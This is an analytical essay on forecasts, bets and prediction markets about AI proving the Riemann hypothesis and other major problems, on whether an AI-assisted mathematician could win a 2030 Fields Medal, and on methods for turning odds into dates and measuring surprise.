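There was also a private bet. On 21 December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won with six weeks to spare. The terms were very good for Litt when he agreed to them. If he thought the chance of a proof was 5%, his expected gain was 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 200 = $180. Zvi observes that Litt could easily have hedged. For instance, if a contract paying $1 in the event of a proof sold for 5 cents, $10 of contracts would have covered his whole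 loss.

| Forecaster | Proof by whom | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic's founders, 2024 | People with AI | By 2029 | Correct, with over two years to spare |
| Schwartz against Litt, December 2024 | Anyone | Even odds on a proof by the end of 2026 | Schwartz won |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Anyone | Median of December 2059 | 33 years too late |
| Manifold, 2025–26 | People with AI | 8% to 20% by 2028 | Depends on a journal |
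| Manifold, 2025–26 | AI alone | 3% by 2028 | Not met by this proof |
| Manifold, April 2026 | OpenAI | 3% before 2027 | Anthropic's mathematician was first |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Anyone | Median in the 2040s | At least 13 years too late |
| Tao, October 2026 | People with AI | Perhaps 2050 | About 24 years too late |
| Metaculus, November 2026 | Anyone | Median of 2035 | About nine years too late |

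Forecasters did much better at predicting whether the Riemann hypothesis was true than when it would be settled. In December 2024, 63 users forecasting on Metaculus' question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* gave the hypothesis a 92% chance of being true, assuming someone settled it by 2100.

### Why so few saw it coming

Well before the proof, Tao gave the best reason to expect a long wait. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. AI had mostly succeeded by applying known techniques, so the hypothesis looked like a bad target for it. Alpöge's description of the proof suggests that Tao was right about what the problem needed, and that it was a mistake to think AI couldn't help supply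 it, though mathematicians can't be sure until they understand the proof.

Forecasters also had no trend to extrapolate. So few people were attempting the problem that there was no steady series of partial results that seemed to be approaching a proof. Claude's failure in the summer was another reason for doubt.

Public signs also pointed in the other direction, and they became stronger from August. Claude's new bound on the zeros was a bigger advance than mathematicians had made in over forty years. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September and a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October. A forecaster who took these seriously had good grounds to raise the chance of a proof in 2026 to several per cent, as the superforecasters may have done, but 50% would have been much harder to justify.

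As with Navier–Stokes, other evidence was not public. Anthropic had not released the model, and Alpöge had the main breakthrough five days before he announced it.

Explanations offered since the announcement deserve less weight. One is that the problem was easier than everybody had thought. Häggström regards this as mostly a way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, and quotes Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, who replied that finding far more efficient AI algorithms might be "easier than expected" too. The early date alone can't establish whether the problem was easy or the system was strong. A correct proof by Masullo or a short version of Alpöge's would help determine which.

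Correct guesses can also seem more prescient in hindsight than they were. In July 2026 a social media user called Myk wrote a story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, one day after Alpöge's actual announcement and the same day as the Lean certificate. In the story, the proof fits in a tweet, and someone has overturned Gödel's theorems by the following February. With enough people inventing dates, one of them was bound to come close. Schwartz's bet is better evidence of foresight because he committed money to a fixed deadline almost two years ahead, though he could have been lucky too.

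## The Fields Medal itself: forecasts for 2030 and what the medal rewards

The next Fields Medal jury would have had an easy decision if a 30-year-old had proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, but Alpöge had Claude's help, which makes the decision much harder. Few forecasters have tried to predict the outcome. There seems to be no widely traded prediction market on whether an AI system, or a person who relied on one, will win a medal in 2030. In the Financial Times article *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (June 2025), Anjana Ahuja wrote that the prospect of a machine winning "still feels reassuringly distant", but she gave no date or probability. The numerical forecasts are for related events.

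### Markets that come close

Manifold's *Who will win the 2026 Fields Medals?* listed only people. Each winner counted for 25% because four were expected, so dividing a person's price by 25% gives their implied chance of a medal. At one reading before the ceremony, the prices implied a 92% chance for Hong Wang (priced at 23%), 84% for Jacob Tsimerman (21%) and 12% for Yu Deng (3%), all of whom won. An AI system could only have counted under "Other", which was at 8%, and the market's creator would have had to decide whether it was a "person who wins".

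Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* sets a standard closer to the medal. It resolves YES if AI can solve any problem that fits on a sheet of paper and that "a team of Fields medalists" can solve. The AI must also beat the best people on cost and speed, and get top marks on every mathematical benchmark. In late October 2025, the market had 87 traders and its probability was 19%.

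Traders get their stakes back if artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes first. The creator defines AGI as the automation of essentially all work that people can do remotely. The refund excludes the scenarios in which AI progresses fastest, so 19% understates the chance traders gave AI of matching the medallists by 2030. If they thought AGI had a 20% chance of coming first and could also do a medallist's work, the overall chance would be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.19, or about 35%.

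The market's terms don't require research taste, because the AI "just has to be superhuman at answering questions, not asking them". One trader, who had bet thousands in play money on NO, imagined an AI that wrote 300 *Annals* papers by finding counterexamples. He wrote that it would be the greatest mathematician ever by some measures, but that it would be "stupid" to resolve the market YES if people were still needed. The creator replied that the AI didn't have to make mathematicians obsolete. The market could therefore resolve YES for a system that had never posed a problem or invented a concept.

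The PhD student's market on whether AI will be better than every human at proving theorems stood at 18% in April 2026, according to Manifold, but it had only 12 traders. Its terms are easier to meet than its title suggests. For a typical open conjecture, a public AI system working alone must be more likely to find a proof within a year than a mathematician working without AI. Most open conjectures remain unsolved in a given year, so if mathematicians solve 3% of them after a year of serious work, an AI that solves 4% is enough. The 18% looks low after the autumn's results, although OpenAI and Anthropic obtained the most famous ones with models that the public couldn't use.

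One Metaculus question, *Will a Fields medalist have spent at least a year*, mentions both the medal and AI, but it is about medallists trying AI safety research. In June 2026 its 24 forecasters gave 21% for 2030 and 49.9% for 2036. A month later Tsimerman, who had already moved his research towards AI safety, won the medal. If he continues for a year, the 21% forecast will have been much too low.

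### What medallists expect

Tsimerman has made the boldest forecast of any recent medallist. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), published on the day he received his medal, he said that AI "will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years", which means by July 2028, eighteen months before the next jury makes its choice. He named no test that would settle whether the forecast had come true. He has acted on it by no longer taking graduate students, who he fears would be preparing for a career that may not exist. On the day of the award he also announced that he was joining OpenAI, which suggests that he believes his forecast but also gives him an interest in being right.

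Timothy Gowers expects the same outcome but is less sure of the date. In July 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann announcements, he wrote in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that AI would at some point surpass people at every part of mathematics, including posing problems, formulating definitions and building theories. He thought this might happen within two to three years, but also that people might "get lucky" and go on doing interesting mathematics with AI for quite a bit longer.

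Yu Deng, another of the 2026 medallists, told the South China Morning Post that he didn't believe AI could ever solve all mathematical problems, according to The News International's *Chinese Fields Medalist winner makes unusual AI bet* (2026). He had joked online that he would go home and write a romance novel if it did. Deng and Gowers could both be right, because logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide every mathematical statement. An AI could therefore surpass every living mathematician and still leave problems open. Deng also made a prediction that is easier to check: he expects the present upheaval to pass "in the next year or two" and mathematics to adapt.

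Some older forecasts by medallists have held up better than others. In interviews with Epoch AI around the launch of FrontierMath in late 2024, Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so", and Terence Tao didn't expect AI to do research unassisted within three or four years. If OpenAI's account of the unit distance result is accurate, a model did unassisted research at least once in under two years. Tao's forecast a year later was better. He told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and settle a few high-profile ones. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October 2026.

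### Could the union name a system in 2030?

The age rule does not explicitly exclude a machine, but the mathematicians who run the union have made their view of credit fairly clear. On 2 June 2026, a group of 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference at Leiden University the previous September. They ask mathematicians to disclose any use of AI and to publish in refereed journals, and they hold that credit and responsibility belong to people and "should not be given to automated systems".

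The IMU endorsed the declaration. Its vice president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that mathematics "is, and should always remain, a profoundly human endeavour". The secretary general, Christoph Sorger, was more guarded. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reports that he didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, told Scientific American that AI could be "extremely useful and helpful" but that this benefit was becoming small compared with "the huge mess around it".

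The endorsement doesn't bind a Fields jury, and the union could change its mind by 2030. But to give a medal to an AI system, it would have to reverse both this position and the 2016 committee's unanimous view that the medals reward individuals. A probability above 1% that it does so in 2030 would be hard to defend, however good the systems become.

### Alpöge's only chance

The declaration gives a jury much less help in deciding which person deserves the credit. Alper and colleagues write that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". On that view, the Riemann proof belongs to a great many people, but the union gives medals to individuals. Neither the declaration nor Tillmann's statement mentions prizes. Gowers, who didn't sign the declaration, asked what affirming human authorship would mean for the unit distance problem. People explained the proof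 very well and the model relied on earlier human work, but nobody has credited the solution to a person, and Gowers thinks nobody should.

Alpöge will be young enough for a Fields Medal in 2030 but not in 2034. He was 34 in late November 2026, according to Hindustan Times, so he was born between late 1991 and late 1992.

A columnist in The New Indian Express imagines the union either giving him the "Father of All Fields Medal" or overlooking him because he broke the conventions of mathematics. The column also calls his work before he joined Anthropic solid and incremental. If that's fair, his case depends on the Riemann and Navier–Stokes results, and on how much of them the jury attributes to him. The medal is also partly for "the promise of future achievement", which is hard to judge if the next model may produce such results without him.

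The timing favors him, because if the next jury keeps to the last one's timetable, it will decide around the end of 2029, when the proof will be three years old. The jury also doesn't have to wait for a journal to publish the proof. The International Mathematical Union offered Perelman a medal in 2006 for proofs he had only posted online.

The jury could also avoid the question of what Claude did by honouring Luis Martínez-Zoroa for ideas he had without AI. His method lies behind the Navier–Stokes proofs, and he is probably young enough for 2030, having completed his doctorate in 2021. Masullo would be another candidate if he is young enough and his rival proof is correct. Williams reports that mathematicians are still working through that proof.

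The 2026 Fields Medals were almost certainly for human work, because the jury had chosen the winners by January, months before AI produced anything of comparable rank. They may not be the last medals that people win by themselves, since juries consider a whole career and someone could win in 2030 mainly for great work done in 2024.

A jury may also be unable to tell how much of a candidate's work an AI system did. To improve his chances, Tsimerman gave up side projects for what he called "high-return" ones. Quanta Magazine describes one of them, a paper with Arul Shankar that he had put off because of its dense technical details. The two spent several months on the calculations and posted the paper in August 2025. A candidate for 2030 would probably hand much of that work to a model. If "AI-assisted" includes such help, an AI-assisted medal in 2030 is close to certain and would reveal little.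 A bet on a medal for work done largely by an AI system would be more informative, but someone would have to judge the AI's share from a record that the candidate controls. With several plausible candidates and no precedent, any probability from 10% to 40% seems defensible.

### Fields-level work, with or without a medal

The remaining meaning of "an AI wins", that an AI does Fields-level work, may already have come true. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is clearly Fields-level work, but Alpöge guided the AI, so it is disputable whether the work was the AI's own. OpenAI reports little human guidance behind its October manuscripts, which include the quasi-Riemann proof, but outsiders haven't been able to confirm this.

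Three more years of progress will probably remove this doubt. A forecaster who counts a proof of a great conjecture as Fields-level work should put the probability for 2030 well over 90%. But many medallists deny that a proof is what makes mathematics great.

### The letter of the 25 medallists

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a joint declaration. The signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, to Deng (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). In the declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the medallists begin by accepting that language models can solve major open problems in many fields. They object that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, while for mathematicians a solution is "only a tool and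 proxy" for understanding.

Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* prints the whole letter in Romanian. According to the letter, solving a famous problem used to be a clear sign that new methods and points of view had appeared. Other mathematicians then studied and simplified them over years of conferences and discussions. A jury that rewarded the solution could therefore be fairly confident that it was also rewarding the ideas. If a machine can solve the problem without giving people the ideas, the solution is no longer a reliable sign of them.

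Tsimerman's career shows how work on a hard problem can produce methods that are useful elsewhere. According to Quanta Magazine, a group based in France had proved the André–Oort conjecture, about special points in certain geometric spaces, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Pila found another approach that didn't need this assumption but handled only the simplest case. Tsimerman extended it in his dissertation, and in 2021 he, Pila and Ananth Shankar completed the proof. He had also used tools from this work in Hodge theory, where in 2018 he and two colleagues proved a conjecture from the 1970s. If a machine had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 2010, the French group's proof would have been complete, and mathematicians would have had less reason to develop the approach that later proved useful elsewhere, though they might have developed it anyway for some other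 problem.

Tao wrote that the letter grew out of a week's discussion and that the signatories had no time to consult more widely. The letter marked a change in his position. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026) that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier. In the same week, other mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had been planning before the Navier–Stokes news. By 18 September the letter had over 7,000 signatures.

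### The case that proofs are not enough

The medallists' argument is older than language models. William Thurston, also a medallist, wrote in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He thought they succeed if they help people think more clearly about mathematics. He had learned this from experience. As a young man, he proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, so quickly that others left the field, believing he would leave little for them to prove. He later put more effort into helping people understand his methods.

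Tao's view of the Riemann proof is much the same. The New Indian Express quotes him as saying, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". He compared it to strip-mining, which leaves the landscape barren. The remark fairly describes the first weeks, when nobody had read the 17 million lines of code, but it is too early to judge what the proof will eventually teach. Eugenia Cheng went further in a comment reported in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. She compared the proof to a helicopter that flies to the top of Everest, a great achievement that has nothing to do with mountaineering. Her comparison fits people who value the climb, but someone who had spent years proving theorems that assume the hypothesis also wanted to know whether it was true.

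Daniel Litt's two examples of concepts that a model might be unable to invent both come from Fields medallists. Alexander Grothendieck, who won in 1966, introduced schemes, and Peter Scholze, who won in 2018, introduced perfectoid spaces. Quanta Magazine's *A Master of Numbers and Shapes Who Is Rewriting Arithmetic* (2018) quotes Michael Rapoport, Scholze's doctoral adviser, as saying that Scholze's "theories and concepts" had transformed the field.

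Scholze first became famous in 2010, when, as a 22-year-old student, he found a way to redo in 37 pages a proof that had taken up a 288-page book. The theorem was already known, so a benchmark that counts solved problems would not have counted his proof. The Riemann proof now needs the same kind of work on a far larger scale. Scholze thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, an article from the IMA, a British learned society that welcomes the Leiden Declaration, quotes him as saying that the goal of research is "human understanding of mathematics".

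### Three replies

Past Fields Medals don't show whether juries reward solutions or new ideas, because people who solved great problems nearly always brought new ideas too. Defenders of AI mathematics can point out that juries have often honoured solved problems. Wang and Tsimerman, for example, are both best known for proving conjectures. Tsimerman calls mathematics a "goal-oriented endeavor" in which, up close, "you just want to win", but his adviser, Peter Sarnak, calls him a theory builder as well as a problem solver. The four colour theorem might have forced a jury to decide whether a solution was enough, since its proof relied on a computer and gave little insight. But Appel and Haken, who proved it, were both over 40 and so ineligible.

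A more promising reply is that the explanation can come later. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although the proof took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen suggests it may likewise "take a village" to interpret what an AI produces. His employer competes in this race, but the quick explanations of the unit distance proof and the Jacobian counterexample are good evidence for his view.

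However, those were much smaller objects than the Riemann proof. People also need a reason to explain proofs, and the present system of credit gives them little. Gowers proposes that if one person gets a language model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another works out the solution and explains it to everybody else, the person who explains it should get "the lion’s share of the credit".

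Gowers also didn't sign the medallists' letter, but he worries about the same loss. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The literature would survive, but nobody would know how to use it, and reviving the subject would take decades. He fears that AI could have a similar effect, more slowly, if people lose the motivation to spend years becoming experts. He also sees a weakness in his own proposal, because a future model might write a better textbook than any person could.

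The last reply is that models may learn to build theories. Borcherds told Epoch AI that he gives little weight to claims that AI can never do certain things because it lacks real understanding. Twenty or thirty years earlier, strong chess players had told him that computers would soon stop improving for that reason, and they never did. Chess is an imperfect comparison, because a game has a clear result, while mathematicians decide whether a definition is good by using it, often for years. Claude's chain of theta lifts may turn out to be a real conceptual advance, but for now the main evidence for that is Alpöge's own account.

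### What to look for before 2030

How people use the Riemann proof will show which side is right. If understanding follows proof, by the end of 2029 specialists outside Anthropic should be able to teach the argument in an ordinary lecture course and should have used its methods to prove theorems that don't just follow from the hypothesis. If Tao is right about strip-mining, nearly all the papers that cite the proof will use only its result. Citation counts can't distinguish the two outcomes, because many theorems already assumed the hypothesis and their authors will cite the proof whether or not they understand it. Papers written largely by AI should not count as evidence of understanding unless their authors can explain the method at a blackboard.

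Theory building needs a different test, which is whether mathematicians find an AI's definition useful enough to adopt and build on. Passing it will probably take longer. Scholze introduced perfectoid spaces about seven years before his medal, so even if an AI invents a brilliant definition in 2027, mathematicians might not have recognized its value by the time the jury meets.

The jury's choice will also be evidence of what the medal rewards. If the jury passes over Alpöge and honours someone who made his proof intelligible, it will have endorsed Thurston's view. A medal for Alpöge would be harder to interpret, because he may have explained the proof himself by then.

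## What the odds say about expected progress

The best-remembered forecasts about AI and mathematics predicted slower progress than occurred, but others were accurate. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users for the chance of a solution before July 2025. The median answer from 73 people was 1%, and no solution came. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that survey respondents expected a best FrontierMath score of 40% in 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts on another question, listed by Metaculus (2021), were much less accurate. In October 2025, the median date 12 forecasters gave for a disproof of the smoothness conjecture for the Navier–Stokes equations was 2081, but OpenAI claimed a disproof eleven months later.

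The last column of this table compares each event with the deadline of the bet or the median date of the forecast.

| Question | Forecast made | Odds or median | Judge | Outcome | Early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | February 2022 | 8% (Christiano), 16% (Yudkowsky) | The bettors | Yes, July 2025 | 5 months before the deadline |
| AI can write *Annals*-quality papers by March 2030 | March 2025 | At most 25% (Litt) | Litt | Conceded, August 2026 | Conceded 3½ years before the deadline |
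| AI routinely proves theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | Even chance by about 2045 | Nobody | Disputed | Unknown |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | Before July 2025 | 1% | Metaculus | No | Forecast was right |
| Best FrontierMath score in 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 40% | Epoch AI | 40.7% | On time |
| Anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 | December 2024 | Even odds | The bettors | Yes, November 2026 | 6 weeks before the deadline |
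| Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 2035 | Metaculus | November 2026 | About 9 years early |
| Anyone solves the next Millennium problem | October 2025 | July 2030 | Metaculus | Claimed, September 2026 | Nearly 4 years early, if accepted |
| Anyone disproves Navier–Stokes smoothness | October 2025 | 2081 | Metaculus | Claimed, September 2026 | About 55 years early, if accepted |
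| AI, working independently, solves a Millennium problem and a journal publishes it | June 2026 | December 2035 | Metaculus | Open | Unknown |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | August–September 2025 | 20% | Clay Mathematics Institute, plus five mathematicians on AI's share | Open | Unknown |

Private bets settled fastest, because the two bettors only had to agree that the bet was over. The questions still open depend on journals and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which may take years to rule on proofs that already exist.

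Forecasters were also more accurate over short periods. Their one-year forecasts for FrontierMath were almost exactly right. But AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that only 23% of the panel's experts thought AI would solve FrontierMath by 2030, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

### From a medal back to an ability

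The chance of an award is a poor measure of expected AI progress, because three things have to happen before the jury decides. An AI system must become able to do the work, somebody must choose to use it for that work, and the jury must honour the result:

P(award) = P(ability) × P(use, given ability) × P(recognition, given both)

This example uses invented probabilities to calculate the chance that someone wins a Fields Medal in 2030 for mathematics that an AI system largely did. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system can do Fields-level work early enough. If it can, there is a 60% chance that a person young enough for the medal uses it to produce such work in time. If that happens, there is a 25% chance that the jury gives that person a medal for it. The chance of the award is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.25, or 13.5%.

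A reader who sees only the 13.5% can't tell that the forecaster gives the ability a 90% chance. A product of probabilities is never larger than any of its factors, so the reader can conclude only that the forecaster gives the ability at least a 13.5% chance. News about AI would also barely change this forecast. If the ability became certain, the chance of a medal would rise to 15%, but if the jury became twice as willing to honour such work, it would rise to 27%. The same bet would have depended mainly on AI progress in a year when the ability had only a 5% chance, but by late 2026 it depends mostly on the jury.

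Forecasters often leave out the middle factor. Hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but Alpöge had wanted to prove it for years. Hindustan Times reports that after graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told CNN Türk that solving it was his dream. Alpöge writes that as a student he secretly planned to attempt it decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. He also worked at the company that owned the model. Without somebody like him, the same version of Claude might have been capable of the proof for months before anyone found out.

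### From odds to a date

Odds for different deadlines are easier to compare as dates. The simplest conversion assumes that an event has the same chance h of happening in every year until it happens. The chance that it happens within t years is then

1 − (1 − h)^t

and the median is the value of t for which this equals 50%.

Litt's odds on the *Annals* bet imply at most a 25% chance that AI will meet the bet's terms within five years of March 2025. If the chance is exactly 25% and h, the yearly chance of success, is constant, then h is about 5.6% and the median date is 2037. In April 2026, with just under four years left, Besiroglu's Manifold market stood at 63% for the same deadline. That implies an h of about 22% and a median date in early 2029, eight years earlier.

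Besiroglu's market had also stood at 63% in October 2025. More time remained before the deadline then, so that price implied a yearly chance of about 20% and a median date in late 2028. Because the deadline was fixed, the same price in April implied faster progress from then on, but a slightly later median date.

If progress accelerates, assuming a constant yearly chance can put the median years too late. Suppose the yearly chance starts at about 1% in March 2025 and roughly doubles every year. The total over five years can still be 25%, but most of it falls in the last two, and the sixth year alone adds about another 25 percentage points. The median is then the middle of 2031 instead of 2037. Litt's odds are compatible with both dates, so we can't infer from them which he had in mind.

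Uncertainty about a problem's difficulty has the opposite effect. If several years pass without a solution, the problem was probably harder than it looked, so a forecaster should lower the chance for the following year. Metaculus forecasts from early 2025 of when an AI would independently solve a Millennium problem fit this pattern. They gave a 39.3% chance of a solution before 2030. At a constant yearly chance, that would put the median in late 2031, but the forecasters' median was December 2033.

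Comparing prices for the same event at different deadlines can show whether traders have thought about its timing. Zvi reports that after the Riemann proof, the odds on real-money markets that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. The odds of a verified solution in the remaining 37 days of 2026 were 16%. At a constant rate, 16% in 37 days would mean about 85% before 2028. Both prices could make sense if traders suspected that a laboratory already had a proof and was about to announce it, which was plausible after Navier–Stokes. Zvi thought that the market had overreacted and that 16% was too high, but that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

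Some forecasts are too imprecise to convert into expected progress. Litt told Epoch AI that his numbers came "primarily" from "vibes". He joked that in AI forecasting "five years" means soon, and that any longer period means "anything from five years to never".

### Measuring surprise

If a forecaster gives an event probability p and it happens, the surprise is log2(1/p) bits. Christiano gave the Olympiad gold 8%, so his surprise was 3.6 bits. Yudkowsky's was 2.6, so his forecast scored one bit better. An *Annals*-quality paper by AI before the deadline would be a 2-bit surprise for someone who gave it 25%. For a forecaster who gave a Millennium solution before July 2025 a 1% chance, its absence was a surprise of only about 0.01 bits, so a correct forecast of this kind attracts no attention.

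The Riemann proof was a larger surprise. Litt gave a 15% chance that somebody would prove the hypothesis within ten years in the podcast interview with Epoch AI, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) dates to January 2026. He thought mathematicians had a vague idea of what a proof should look like because André Weil had proved an analogous statement about curves, but nobody knew how to adapt Weil's steps to the whole numbers. At a constant rate, 15% over ten years implies about a 1.4% chance of a proof by 20 November, or 6.1 bits of surprise.

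These measures of surprise can be added together only if the milestones are independent. If a forecaster gave each of three independent milestones an 8% chance and all three happened, the total surprise would be 3 × 3.6, or about 11 bits. The forecaster would have given that outcome a chance of only about 1 in 2,000, which would be a good reason to disregard their future forecasts.

But milestones in mathematics tend to arrive together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the forecaster gives fast progress a 10% chance, and that each milestone has an 80% chance if progress is fast and no chance if it is slow. Each milestone still has a 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% chance overall, and the first to happen still brings 3.6 bits of surprise. The forecaster then knows that progress is fast, so the second and third have an 80% chance each and add only 0.3 bits each. The total is 4.3 bits, compared with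 11 if the milestones were independent, and the chance of all three happening is about 5%, a hundred times higher than under independence.

This forecaster made one mistake, about the speed of progress, and it may not have been a bad one. A better test is whether forecasts for the later milestones rose after the first one happened. The Metaculus question about an AI working independently did badly on this test. The probability it showed for a qualifying solution before 2030 fell from 39.3% to 26.8% in about six months, by August 2025, too quickly for the passing of time to explain much of the drop. It then barely moved, and was 26.5% in June 2026, after the unit distance result.

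The same problem affects attempts to find the best forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes plans to identify the people who were most accurate on its coding questions and ask what they believe about other topics, but the most accurate people may simply be those who expected fast progress.

At least one later surprise was new, though. Jonathan Keating already knew about the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, and he called the second result "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times. If he had learned all he needed to know about the trend from the first proof, the second should have shocked him less.

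### Who sets the odds, and which ones people remember

Many of the probabilities come from very few people. Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029 in July 2025, about twice the Metaculus figure a month later. The Manifold market had 46 traders and about Ṁ2,400 in play-money volume, while Metaculus had 18 forecasters. Unlike Manifold, Metaculus required the AI to work independently. With groups this small, it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the wording and how much from who took part. Play-money traders also lose interest, and one trader on Besiroglu's market admitted forgetting about it and was surprised at how far the price had fallen.

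Larger panels have a different weakness, since the median can hide disagreement. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the LEAP experts gave a median probability of 60% to AI helping with a Millennium problem by 2040, with the top quartile at 81% and the bottom quartile at 30%. Tetlock and Karger attribute about half of the total variance in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. A panel with a few more people from AI companies, or a few more economists, could have produced a noticeably different median.

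The bets readers hear about are also a biased sample. People retell the story of Schwartz's $200 because he won against the odds, but they rarely mention the 73 forecasters who correctly predicted that nothing would happen by July 2025. Some collections are selective on purpose. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs "the loudest public predictions", which favours bold claims by famous people. By September 2026 it had settled five of these predictions and counted four as failures.

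AI companies choose which results the public sees. Litt told Epoch AI that some laboratories were doing real science and others mainly public relations. He recalled a paper in which OpenAI's researchers tried ten open problems from a conference's proceedings and solved one, which at least showed how many they had attempted. He said a success depends partly on the AI's ability and partly on how easy the problem was, and outsiders can't separate the two if the company picks the problem after the AI has solved it. As Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi, points out, the Riemann hypothesis is the best answer to this objection because people had named it as a test long before.

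A trader on Besiroglu's market treated overstated claims about AI as good predictions of what it would do soon. The trader recalled that the company Sakana had almost got an AI-written research paper through peer review. Later the same year, another company reported that a leading conference on language processing had accepted one.

Some bettors have a commercial interest in the bets they make. Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, which Marginal Revolution describes as an "RL environment company". It makes tasks that AI companies can use to train their models by reinforcement learning. A public bet that AI will match top mathematicians is good publicity for such a firm, and $250 is a small price for it. He might have taken the bet even if he expected to lose money, which is a reason not to treat his stake as evidence of what he privately believed. But people who work on AI also know more about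 it, and Besiroglu was right where a mathematician without his commercial interest was wrong.

The wording of a question can decide how a bet resolves, whatever the AI does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes prediction markets for offering few questions and for resolution criteria that repeatedly surprise people. The same problem could arise with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which uses an outside force that the official wording allows but some mathematicians may call a "loophole", according to Scientific American. A forecaster who was thinking only of the unforced version could lose a bet without being wrong about the mathematics.

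### Does mathematics predict other abilities?

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when general AI will arrive. In July 2026, Metaculus' median forecasts were August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, so the experts gave it roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Under the institute's demanding definition, the AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

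In that same July, Metaculus users expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, about a decade after general AI, but the proof came first. Either progress as a whole is faster than forecasters expected, in which case 2032 is also too late, or they misjudged where mathematics fell in the order of advances, and the early proof is weak evidence about when the others will come.

The second view rests on how companies train their models. Software can check a proof in Lean, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that pass. Few other jobs offer such a clear signal. Williams suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky accepts much of this argument and draws an alarming conclusion. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including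 improving AI itself. If he is right, progress in mathematics would matter a great deal even if it didn't predict progress on tasks like planning a wedding.

Others expect the reasoning itself to carry over to other fields. Jeremy Avigad, who directs a research institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies are interested in mathematics because they see its precision, combined with machine learning, as the key to general intelligence. Litt also argued to Epoch AI in January 2026 that mathematics wasn't special, and that models couldn't do good research for the same reason they couldn't do any task that takes a person six months. On that view, a model that did excellent mathematical research would have overcome the obstacle to such long tasks in every field.

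Litt's concession in August weakens this inference, since he decided that the models had managed without some of the missing skills. He had already given one reason this could happen. A person who has never seen a useful intermediate result must work it out, but a model may have memorized it, so the same question tests different things in each. Epoch AI's data fit this explanation. FrontierMath's problem writers rate each problem for the background knowledge, length of work and creativity it requires. Models scored worse on problems with higher ratings for the first two, but the creativity rating made no difference.

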